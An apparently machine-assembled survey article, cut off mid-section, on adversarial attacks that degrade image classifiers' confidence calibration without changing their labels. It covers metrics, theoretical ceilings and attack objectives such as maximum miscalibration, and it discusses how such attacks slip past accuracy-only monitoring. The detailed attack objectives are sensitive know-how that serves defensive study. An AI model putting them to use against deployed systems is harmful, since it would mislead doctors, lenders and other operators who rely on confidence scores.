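# Adversarial attacks that degrade model calibration rather than accuracy

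## What calibration is and why someone would attack it

A calibration attack makes a machine-learning classifier's confidence misleading while leaving its predicted labels, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. The attacker usually alters an input very slightly, for instance by changing a photograph's pixels too little for a person to notice, but some attackers corrupt the model's training instead. The subject grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer. A calibration attack instead changes the probability that the model attaches to its answer, and many systems use that probability to determine whether anyone checks the answer.

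### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of K classes. Given an image, a neural network first computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $r_1, \dots, r_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest probability, and the confidence is that probability. Suppose the classes cat, dog and fox have logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is "cat" and the confidence is 84%. If the cat logit falls to 2.5 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become roughly 55%, 33% and 12%, and the label is still "cat". An attacker can therefore change the confidence substantially without changing the label, because the label depends only on which logit is largest,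 while the confidence depends on how far ahead it is.

A confidence of 84% is worth having only if predictions at that level turn out right about 84% of the time. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(F = y \mid Z = z) = z$$

where F is the predicted class, y the true class and Z the confidence. Of all the predictions that a calibrated model makes with confidence z, a fraction z are correct. The condition applies to a set of predictions, since any single prediction is simply right or wrong. It is also separate from accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% has perfect calibration, whereas one that is right 97% of the time and always reports 60% has terrible calibration.

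Researchers inspect calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort a model's test predictions into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every bin on the diagonal. A bin below the diagonal, such as one with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, shows overconfidence, and a bin above it shows underconfidence. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, drew these diagrams for ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. The network was right 96.6% of the time, with an average confidence of 93.6%. An attack designed to lower confidence reduced the average to 60.5% and moved the bins far off the diagonal, while accuracy stayed at 96.6%.

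### Ordinary adversarial examples

Attacks on calibration use the tools of ordinary adversarial attacks, in which the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, small enough to escape notice, to an input $x$ so that the model misclassifies $x + \delta$. The usual limit is on the l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested bounds of 0.0005, 0.005 and 0.05 on colour intensities that run from 0 to 1. The middle value is a little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

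Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss $L(f(x), y)$, a number that is large when the model $f$ gives the true class $y$ little probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the loss. Taking the sign throws away everything except the direction, and every pixel then moves by the full $\epsilon$. FGSM needs one pass backwards through the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

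$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

After each step, the projection clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD is slower and usually stronger because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes.

A calibration attack can use the same methods, but the attacker tries to raise or lower the model's confidence instead of optimizing the ordinary loss. The attacker accepts only perturbations that meet the label constraint, $F(\tilde{x}) = F(x)$.

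### Why an attacker would leave the label alone

An attacker who can force wrong answers may choose to distort a model's confidence instead, because a drop in accuracy can reveal the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a loan company that lends to the applicants its model is most confident will repay, with a cut-off set by how much risk the company can bear. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company could flip labels, but accuracy would drop and the company's monitoring would raise an alarm. If the attacker instead raises the model's confidence in wrong approvals and lowers it in correct ones, measured accuracy stays the same and the company lends to people who will not repay.

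Leaving the label alone also makes the attack easier. A label attack has to push the input across the decision boundary, the dividing line between two classes, and fails if the push is too weak. An input that has only just crossed the boundary tends to get a low-confidence prediction, so a confidence threshold may catch it anyway. A calibration attack only has to move inputs around on their own side of the boundary. As Galil and El-Yaniv point out, it does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction gets higher confidence than a correct one.

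However, an attack of this kind is stealthy only if the operator monitors accuracy alone. Anyone who can measure accuracy has the true labels, which are also enough to measure calibration. Emde and colleagues write that operators of safety-critical systems regularly monitor both. They add that an attacker may have a second motive, which is to worsen the calibration figures so that the operator notices and takes the model out of service to investigate.

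Attacks on calibration harm whatever relies on the model's confidence. Many operators accept predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and either send the rest to a person or let the model abstain. This works well on clean data. In an example from Galil and El-Yaniv, a small network has about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 99.5% accuracy on the 80% of images where it is most confident. Under their strongest attack on a different network, EfficientNet, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, and a user who kept only those predictions could not have told this from the confidence scores.

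An attack that lowers a model's confidence does harm by giving human reviewers more work. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe a doctor who relies on a model to outline tumours in scans and spends extra time on outlines the model marks as uncertain. An attacker who makes every outline look uncertain adds to the doctor's work without making any outline less accurate. If the backlog grows, patients wait, or staff begin to ignore the uncertainty flag. Ledda and colleagues class this as an attack on availability because people can no longer use the system, even though its outputs are still correct.

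An attacker who raises a model's confidence can keep its errors from being caught. Obadinma and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose classifier misreads a stop sign. If the classifier's confidence is low, the rest of the car's software could treat the reading as doubtful. If an attacker has raised the confidence, the software may act on the misreading and the car may fail to brake. This kind of overconfidence attack can only hide mistakes the model was already making, so it has few predictions to exploit when the model is very accurate, whereas an underconfidence attack can use every correct prediction.

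The most damaging version of the attack also requires the attacker to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv concede this weakness and suggest two ways around it. The attacker can use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels, or can ignore the true labels and raise the confidence of every "approve" while lowering that of every "reject". The doctor and stop sign examples are scenarios that researchers constructed to show what could go wrong, not recorded incidents.

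### What people do with a displayed confidence

These cases assume that people act on the confidence a model reports. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation, with help from a model that was about as good at the task as they were. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. Showing the confidence helped people trust the model when trust was warranted, but did not by itself make the joint decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues think that accuracy also depends on whether the person has information that the model lacks. They had checked that their model was well calibrated, so participants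 were right to rely on its confidence. After a calibration attack, the same reliance would mislead them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options each time. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its average confidence was 60% for one third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

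| Average confidence of the AI | Adopted the AI's advice | Misuse (following wrong advice) | Disuse (rejecting correct advice) | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | – | 83.3% | 6.5% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 41.3% | – | 7.2% |

An error of ten points in either direction removed much of the benefit of having the AI. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. About three quarters recognised it, and those with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its good advice, and overall results in this task did not improve despite the warning.

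A handful of confidently wrong answers may be enough to damage both trust and performance. Obadinma and colleagues report that this happened in user studies by Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, 2023), and that recovery was very difficult. In the same studies, correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, though by less.

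However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions* (2025) reviews a 2022 survey experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI's confidence was overstated, possibly because people who reject too much good advice benefit from being encouraged to accept it. Overstating confidence on every answer can also leave right answers ranked above wrong ones, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that people decide better when a model's confidence separates the two. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack destroys this separation, so the 2022 result gives little reason to think their attack is harmless.

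### Where the idea came from

Several groups claim to have been the first to study such attacks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues worked on Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over class probabilities so that unfamiliar inputs can receive high uncertainty. They used FGSM and PGD to make familiar images look unfamiliar and the reverse, and called themselves "the first to propose attacks targeting uncertainty estimates". Their attacks did not have to keep the predicted label fixed. Galil and El-Yaniv added that requirement in 2021. They acknowledged that the Dirichlet work was similar, and claimed the first algorithm that attacks only the uncertainty estimate of any model using the common estimation methods. In 2023 Ledda and colleagues claimed a "first complete and extensive analysis" of how different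 uncertainty methods hold up. They also wrote that earlier work had considered only attacks aimed at causing wrong predictions, which the 2020 and 2021 papers contradict. Their own attacks manipulate uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct. Obadinma and colleagues then credited Galil and El-Yaniv with first identifying the problem, although Kopetzki and colleagues had published a year earlier, and claimed the "first dedicated study" that covers calibration attacks comprehensively. That narrower claim is easier to defend, because Galil and El-Yaniv had set out to scramble the order of the confidences and said they were not concerned with the values.

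## How miscalibration is measured and how bad it can get with labels fixed

An attack can change the values of a model's confidences, their order, or both, and no single metric captures all of this. The most common metric, expected calibration error (ECE), compares the values with accuracy, while the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends only on the order. A paper's ranking of two attacks can therefore depend on which metric it reports.

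In the formulas below, $z_n$ is the confidence of the n-th of N predictions, and $c_n$ is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A calibration attack can change every $z_n$ but cannot change any $c_n$.

### Expected calibration error

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that nobody can compute this exactly from a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The usual estimate uses the M bins of a reliability diagram:

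$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin m, $\mathrm{acc}$ is their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their average confidence.

Suppose a four-class model makes ten predictions, all at confidence 0.8, and eight are correct. Accuracy equals confidence, so ECE is 0. If an attacker lowers all ten confidences to 0.5, ECE becomes 0.3. Raising them all to 1 gives 0.2. The attacker can increase ECE further by lowering the eight correct predictions to 0.5 and raising the two wrong ones to 1, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Obadinma and colleagues call an attack with this pattern a maximum miscalibration attack.

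An attack can also leave ECE almost unchanged. Suppose the bins are a tenth wide, and the attacker lowers only the correct predictions, from 0.8 to 0.76. All ten predictions stay in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8, where the average confidence is now 0.768 and the accuracy is still 0.8, so ECE is 0.03. Yet every wrong prediction now has a higher confidence than every correct one. ECE would be 0.35 with a separate bin for each confidence value, but in the shared bin, underconfidence on the correct predictions offsets overconfidence on the wrong ones.

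Changing the bins doesn't remove the problem. Emde and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, which changes which predictions are grouped together, but their errors can still cancel. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), researchers can estimate calibration error efficiently if a model's outputs take only a fixed set of binned values, but not if a scaling method leaves them continuous.

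### Measures that do not need bins

Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines*, avoid bins by adapting the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two distributions through their running totals. They sort the predictions from lowest to highest confidence, then keep one running count of correct predictions and one running sum of confidences, both divided by N. The KS calibration error is the largest distance between the two:

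$$\mathrm{KS} = \max_{\sigma}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,z_n \le \sigma}(c_n - z_n)\right|$$

In the shared-bin case, the totals are 0.8 and 0.61 after the eight correct predictions, so KS is 0.19 where ECE was 0.03. If a model is consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident at every confidence level, the gap between the totals only grows, and KS equals the expected calibration error. But KS understates the miscalibration caused by an attack that pushes confidence in both directions, because the totals move apart and then come back together. In experiments by Obadinma and colleagues on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an underconfidence attack produced an ECE of 0.540 and a KS error of 0.479. The maximum miscalibration attack produced an ECE of 0.606 but a KS error of only 0.497.

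The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Its full version compares the probabilities of all K classes with the true label. Emde and colleagues use a top-label version that looks only at the confidence:

$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n - z_n)^2$$

This splits into two parts. If a share $w_v$ of the predictions has confidence $v$, and their accuracy is $a_v$, then

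$$\mathrm{Brier}_{\text{top}} = \sum_v w_v (v - a_v)^2 + \sum_v w_v\, a_v(1 - a_v)$$

The first sum is the calibration term. The second, the refinement term, is zero when each confidence level holds only correct or only wrong predictions. The ten predictions at 0.8 have a calibration term of 0 and a refinement term of 0.16. After the attack moves the correct ones to 0.5 and the wrong ones to 1, the calibration term is 0.40 and the refinement term is 0. Refinement is perfect because the confidences completely separate correct predictions from wrong ones, even though the wrong ones have the higher confidence. The total alone does not show which term changed.

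Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability $p_{n,y_n}$ that the model gave to the true class of input n:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_{n,y_n}$$

The NLL penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit, so a few bad cases can dominate the score. A single wrong prediction at confidence 1 gives the true class zero probability and makes the whole score infinite. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to using either NLL or the Brier score to test whether a model can reject its own errors, because both scores mix the ranking of the confidences with their calibration.

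AURC isolates the order. Accept only the most confident fraction $\varphi$ of the predictions, called the coverage, and let $R(\varphi)$ be the error rate among them. Then

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(\varphi)\,d\varphi$$

On a finite test set of N predictions, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the error rates among the k most confident predictions, for k from 1 to N. With two errors in ten predictions, the AURC ranges from 0.03 when the errors are ranked last to 0.49 when they are ranked first. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that rejecting predictions in arbitrary order leaves the risk at the overall error rate at every coverage, which gives an AURC of 0.20 in this example.

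The table gives results for the ten predictions in each case. NLL is calculated assuming that the model divides the leftover probability evenly among the other three classes.

| Confidences | ECE | KS | Top-label Brier | NLL | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| All at 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |
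| Correct at 0.5, wrong at 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.49 |
| Correct at 0.76, wrong at 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

AURC does not detect the first kind of damage, a uniform change in confidence. It stays at 0.20 when every confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.5, although an operator with a fixed threshold of 0.7 would go from accepting everything to accepting nothing. In the last row, only AURC shows the full extent of the damage to the confidence ranking.

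AURC also has two technical problems. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an existing implementation that treats tied predictions as if they had a real order. For ten predictions all at 0.8, such code could return anything from 0.03 to 0.49, depending on how the file was sorted. Traub and colleagues also show that AURC puts excessive weight on high-confidence errors. Among ten predictions, an error on the most confident one adds 0.29 to the score, while an error on the least confident adds 0.01. They propose dividing the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones, which changes these contributions to 0.10 and 0.01. This substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets. An attack that pushes a few errors to the top of the confidence ranking will therefore look especially severe under AURC. That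 weighting seems fair for a lender that funds only its safest-looking applicants, but less so for a system that rejects only a few doubtful cases.

### The ceilings

The perturbation bound limits what an attacker can achieve in practice, but the label constraint alone sets a ceiling that no attack can pass. The predicted class has the largest of K probabilities that add up to one, so its confidence lies between 1/K and 1. A correct prediction can therefore be at most 1 − 1/K away from the ideal confidence of 1, while a wrong one can be a full 1 away from the ideal of 0. Since averaging within a bin can only cancel gaps and never enlarge them, a model with accuracy q satisfies

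$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|c_n - z_n| \le q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

Obadinma and colleagues state this ceiling as Proposition 3.1 and prove it by giving every correct prediction a confidence of 1/K and every wrong one a confidence of 1, in separate bins. For the four-class example, the ceiling is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. An attack can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling but can't reach it, because at exactly 1/K all the classes tie and there is no clear label to preserve.

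Attacks that push confidence in only one direction have a lower maximum ECE. If every confidence goes to 1, all predictions share one bin with accuracy q, and ECE is 1 − q. If every confidence goes to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, ECE is q − 1/K. These are the largest values possible for a model that is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin, respectively, because ECE is then the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

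These formulas explain a pattern in Obadinma and colleagues' ResNet-50 results. Each cell gives the ECE they measured, followed by its ceiling. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset (accuracy) | ECE before attack | Overconfidence | Underconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (88.1%) | 0.052 | 0.124 / 0.119 | 0.540 / 0.871 | 0.606 / 0.991 |
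| Caltech-101 (96.6%) | 0.035 | 0.028 / 0.034 | 0.361 / 0.956 | 0.397 / 0.990 |
| GTSRB (97.2%) | 0.019 | 0.029 / 0.028 | 0.396 / 0.949 | 0.419 / 0.977 |

Two of the overconfidence figures are slightly above their ceilings. The figures are averages over three runs on samples of 500 images, so small mismatches with the listed accuracy are unsurprising. The underconfidence and maximum miscalibration attacks reached roughly 40% to 60% of their ceilings. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the maximum miscalibration attack's shortfall to the limited number of iterations they ran.

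The overconfidence attack could make the model only slightly overconfident on average, because a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most three points. On Caltech-101, the attack raised average confidence from 93.6% to 99.2%, but ECE fell because the model had started out underconfident. ECE fell more for a vision transformer on the same dataset, from 0.137 to 0.081. A small or falling ECE is a poor measure of harm in such cases. The few wrong predictions may now pass a confidence threshold that used to catch them, and ECE gives them little weight because there are so few.

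The same two limits on confidence also bound the other metrics. KS cannot exceed the larger of q(1 − 1/K) and 1 − q. The top-label Brier score cannot exceed q(1 − 1/K)² + (1 − q), which is 0.65 in the four-class example. Emde and colleagues generalize the Brier bound to an attacker who can move each confidence only within some range. The score is then highest when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest.

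The confidences that give the worst Brier score do not always give the highest ECE, so an attacker has to choose which metric to maximize. For example, suppose an attacker can move the confidence of one correct prediction between 0.6 and 0.9, and that of one wrong prediction between 0.3 and 0.6. Putting both at 0.6 gives the worst Brier score, 0.26, but they then share a bin with an accuracy of 0.5, so ECE is only 0.1. Putting the wrong prediction at 0.5 instead, in the next bin down, lowers the Brier score to about 0.21 but raises ECE to 0.45.

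AURC is worst when the model is more confident in every error than in any correct prediction. With an error rate r, the risk is then 1 up to coverage r and r/φ at any higher coverage φ, which gives an AURC of r(1 + ln(1/r)) on a large test set. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At that accuracy, the best possible AURC is about 0.03, a random order gives 0.24 and the worst order gives 0.58. The results below are for an attack built without access to the model's parameters.

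| Perturbation bound | AURC | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.070 | 0.336 | 0.963 |
| 0.0005 | 0.142 | 0.474 | 1.308 |
| 0.005 | 0.437 | 0.652 | 2.615 |
| 0.05 | 0.457 | 0.656 | 2.494 |

At the smallest bound, ranking images by confidence still picked out errors better than a random order would. At 0.005, it was much worse than random. Between the last two rows, AURC and the Brier score got slightly worse while NLL improved, so which bound did more damage depends on the metric.

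### Zero calibration error without useful confidence

A model can have an ECE of zero and still not help users find its mistakes. If it reports its accuracy as its confidence on every input, as in the first row of the ten-prediction table, a confidence threshold either accepts all its predictions or rejects them all.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) built a recalibration method that gives every image the same confidence, to show how easily it could be mistaken for a good method. They estimated the average accuracy of a popular vision transformer, which scores 85.1% on ImageNet, on 10,000 images and reported that number as the confidence for each of another 40,000. They compared the result with temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides all the logits by a single fitted number.

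| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| One confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant model is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE, but it does poorly on NLL and the Brier score. Chidambaram and Ge recommend that papers always report one of these two metrics alongside ECE. They list several influential calibration papers that reported little beyond ECE and accuracy.

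The constant model is also immune to calibration attacks. Its confidence does not depend on the input, so no perturbation can change it, and as long as the labels stay fixed, its accuracy and ECE stay the same too. If a paper gave only the results under attack, the constant model would look good even on the Brier score. In the ten-prediction example it scores 0.16, against 0.40 for a model after the two-way attack. Its weakness shows up in its AURC, which equals its error rate both before and after an attack. A constant model as accurate as Galil and El-Yaniv's ResNet-50 would have an AURC of 0.24 on clean images, more than three times that network's 0.070.

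A model can have a low ECE after an attack even if its defence doesn't work. The defence may have made the confidences so uniform that they carry no information, or the attack may have happened to move a badly calibrated model's confidences closer to its accuracy. The second seems to have happened when Emde and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network that had been adversarially trained (trained on attacked images), using perturbations that raised its confidence in whatever it predicted. Calibration error fell from 9.0% to 0.9%, presumably because the network had been underconfident before the attack.

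### Shifts and reversals

How much an operator can repair depends on whether the attack shifted the confidences or reversed their order. If an attacker lowers every confidence from 0.8 to 0.5, the operator can in principle fit a map that sends 0.5 back to 0.8. Any shift that preserves the order has such an inverse. But the operator has to know about the shift and which inputs it affects. If only some inputs are under attack, applying the map to every input will also raise the confidence of clean inputs for which 0.5 was correct.

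A reversal is harder to repair because a monotone rescaling, meaning a function of the confidence that never decreases, cannot move a prediction at 0.5 above one at 1. Isotonic regression, which Guo and colleagues describe as arguably the most common recalibration method that assumes no particular formula, fits such a function. Temperature scaling is not strictly monotone when there are more than two classes, since it can swap inputs whose confidences are close. But it applies the same number to all inputs, so it cannot distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

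In the attacked predictions, the correct ones have confidence 0.5 and the wrong ones have confidence 1, so accuracy falls as confidence rises. Isotonic regression can only fit a non-decreasing function, so its best fit would assign both groups the same value, 0.8. This would return ECE to 0 and the top-label Brier score to 0.16, their values before the attack, but the operator still couldn't find the two errors because every prediction would have the same confidence.

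A map that can decrease could do better. The spline method of Gupta and colleagues estimates the probability of being correct at each confidence level without requiring that probability to rise with confidence, so in principle it could map 0.5 to "right" and 1 to "wrong". Fitting it would require labelled examples of the attack, and once clean inputs are mixed with attacked ones, a prediction with confidence 1 could be right or wrong.

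## What the attacks optimise

ECE is hard for an attacker to maximise directly. It is calculated over a whole set of predictions, while an attacker usually alters one input at a time and may never see the others. Binning also makes the gradient of ECE a poor guide. While a prediction stays in its bin, whether ECE rises or falls with its confidence depends on the bin as a whole. Suppose the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 holds nine correct predictions and one wrong one, all at 0.75. The bin is underconfident, and the ECE over these ten predictions is 0.15. An attacker following the gradient would lower all ten confidences, including that of the wrong prediction, but lowering that one to 0.71 raises ECE only to 0.154. Raising it to 1, in a different bin, would give 0.325. The gradient does not capture this larger increase, because ECE jumps when a confidence crosses the edge of a bin. Emde and colleagues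 describe the binned estimate as "neither convex nor differentiable".

Attackers therefore give each input its own loss. ECE equals the average of the individual gaps $|c_n - z_n|$ when no bin mixes correct and wrong predictions, so widening each gap will usually raise ECE. The top-label Brier score is already an average of one squared gap per prediction, so widening each gap raises it directly.

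### Four objectives

Obadinma and colleagues define four attacks, built from two losses. Let k be the class that the model predicts for the original image, and let $p_j(\tilde{x})$ be the probability it gives to class j on the altered image. The underconfidence attack minimises the margin between the top class and the runner-up:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{under}}(\tilde{x}) = p_k(\tilde{x}) - \max_{j \ne k} p_j(\tilde{x})$$

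The overconfidence attack minimises the distance between the confidence and 1:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{over}}(\tilde{x}) = 1 - p_k(\tilde{x})$$

In both cases the prediction must remain k. The attack proposes a small change to the image, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen and the predicted label is still k. It stops when the loss drops below 0.01 or when it reaches the maximum number of attempts, which was 1,000 in the main black-box experiments.

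The other two attacks use one of these two losses for each image. The maximum miscalibration attack uses the underconfidence loss on correct predictions and the overconfidence loss on wrong ones. The random confidence attack draws a target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each image, then raises or lowers the model's confidence towards it.

| Attack | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Needs the true label |
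|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfidence | Lower | Lower | No |
| Overconfidence | Raise | Raise | No |
| Maximum miscalibration | Lower | Raise | Yes |
| Random confidence | Move to a random target | Move to a random target | No |

The attack uses random targets to make confidence unrelated to correctness while keeping the individual confidence values plausible. Obadinma and colleagues argue that this makes it less predictable than the other attacks, since no one can tell in advance whether it will raise or lower the confidence on a given image.

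Their results suggest that, in practice, the random attack mostly acted as a plain underconfidence attack. Their ResNet-50 was right 88.1% of the time on CIFAR-100, so confidences spread evenly between 0.01 and 1 should give an ECE of about 0.39. They measured 0.558, close to the 0.540 of the underconfidence attack, and the two attacks took the same median number of queries, 42.7. The likely reason is that the published pseudocode stops the random attack early only if the confidence exactly equals the target. That almost never happens, so the attack would run past its target and go as far as it could. Most images start with high confidence, so most targets lie below the starting point, and most images would receive a full underconfidence attack. On the traffic signs of GTSRB, this would produce an average confidence of 0.599, which is the figure they report.

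### Attacking without the true label

Only the maximum miscalibration attack requires knowing which predictions are wrong. Emde and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. Their attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single class is the negative logarithm of its probability. The attacker picks either the true class or the predicted class and raises or lowers its probability without changing the predicted label.

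Lowering the true class's probability has much the same effect as a maximum miscalibration attack. If the prediction is correct, the true class is the predicted class, so confidence falls. If the prediction is wrong, some of the probability taken from the true class usually goes to the predicted class, so confidence rises.

The table gives calibration error in percent, computed over bins with equal numbers of predictions. The CIFAR-10 network is a small ResNet under a perturbation bound of 8/255, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50 under a bound of 2/255.

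| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.70 |
| Lower the true class | 18.79 | 47.23 |
| Lower the predicted class | 11.87 | 25.17 |
| Raise the predicted class | 5.19 | 23.72 |
| Raise the true class | 2.49 | 1.06 |

On ImageNet, attacks that used the true label did nearly twice as much damage to calibration as those that didn't. Without the label, raising confidence did almost as much harm as lowering it, because the network makes many mistakes, which leaves more room for overconfidence. The last row shows that pushing probability towards the true class improved calibration at these bounds.

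The advantage of lowering confidence in the true class disappeared on the adversarially trained ImageNet network. Doing so raised the network's calibration error from 9.03% to 11.62%, but lowering confidence in the predicted class raised it to 13.54%. The network was probably already underconfident, so lowering its confidence on every input added to an existing error.

Knowing the true label also helps an attacker less when the model is very accurate. Without it, the attacker can treat every prediction as correct and run the underconfidence attack, which will be the right choice for nearly all of them. On ResNet-50, Obadinma and colleagues found that maximum miscalibration raised ECE by only 0.02 to 0.07 more than the underconfidence attack did. But ECE doesn't fully measure what the attacker loses without labels. The underconfidence attack also lowers the confidence of wrong predictions,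 so it doesn't deliberately rank them above correct ones. An attacker who wants that ranking still needs the true labels or a good substitute.

### The margin loss and two-way ties

Minimising the margin loss does not always minimise confidence, because the loss reaches zero as soon as the top two classes have equal probability, regardless of the other classes. With 100 classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.01, when all classes are equally likely, but the attack may stop at 0.5, when two classes have 0.5 each and the other 98 have zero. Zero loss guarantees the lowest possible confidence only when there are two classes.

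Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *The Confidence Trap*, a study of attacks on graph data. They point out that the worst case is an equal probability for every class, rather than a small gap between the top two. They also object that the loss lowers the top class and raises the runner-up with the same force however close the two already are, so a step can easily push the runner-up past the top class and change the label.

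A simple calculation shows how far two-way ties would hold the attack back. Suppose a maximum miscalibration attack leaves every correct prediction at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1. At the 88.1% accuracy of the CIFAR-100 network, ECE is then

$$0.881 \times 0.5 + 0.119 \times 1 \approx 0.56$$

The measured value was 0.606, while the label constraint sets a ceiling of 0.991. Ties between two classes therefore account for most of the shortfall. Obadinma and colleagues instead attribute it to the limited number of iterations.

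Their own data give reasons to doubt that explanation for CIFAR-100. When they varied the limit from 100 to 5,000 iterations, ECE began to level off near 500, and higher limits added little. With the usual limit of 1,000, the attack finished after a median of 41.5 queries. Raising the limit would not help an attack that has already met its stopping rule, which allows it to end with the top two classes at probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495.

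The measured ECE is slightly higher than the two-way tie predicts, probably because some of the probability went to other classes. The loss is also zero when the top two classes tie at 0.4 and the remaining 0.2 goes elsewhere. The average confidence after the attack was 0.502, so if the wrong predictions were all close to 1, the correct ones must have averaged about 0.43.

On the other two datasets, too few iterations or too tight a perturbation bound may well have limited the attack. Two-way ties would give an ECE of about 0.52 on Caltech-101 and 0.51 on GTSRB, but the attack produced only 0.397 and 0.419, so many images evidently never reached a tie.

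How much the size of a drop in confidence matters depends on how the operator uses the confidence score. If a system sends every prediction below 0.7 to a human reviewer, a correct prediction at 0.5 causes the same extra work as one at 0.01. The difference does affect expected calibration error (ECE) and any decision that uses the score itself, such as a loan price based on the predicted probability of default.

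### Aiming for a uniform distribution

An attacker who wants the lowest possible confidence can choose a loss that is smallest when all classes are equally likely. One such loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the uniform distribution:

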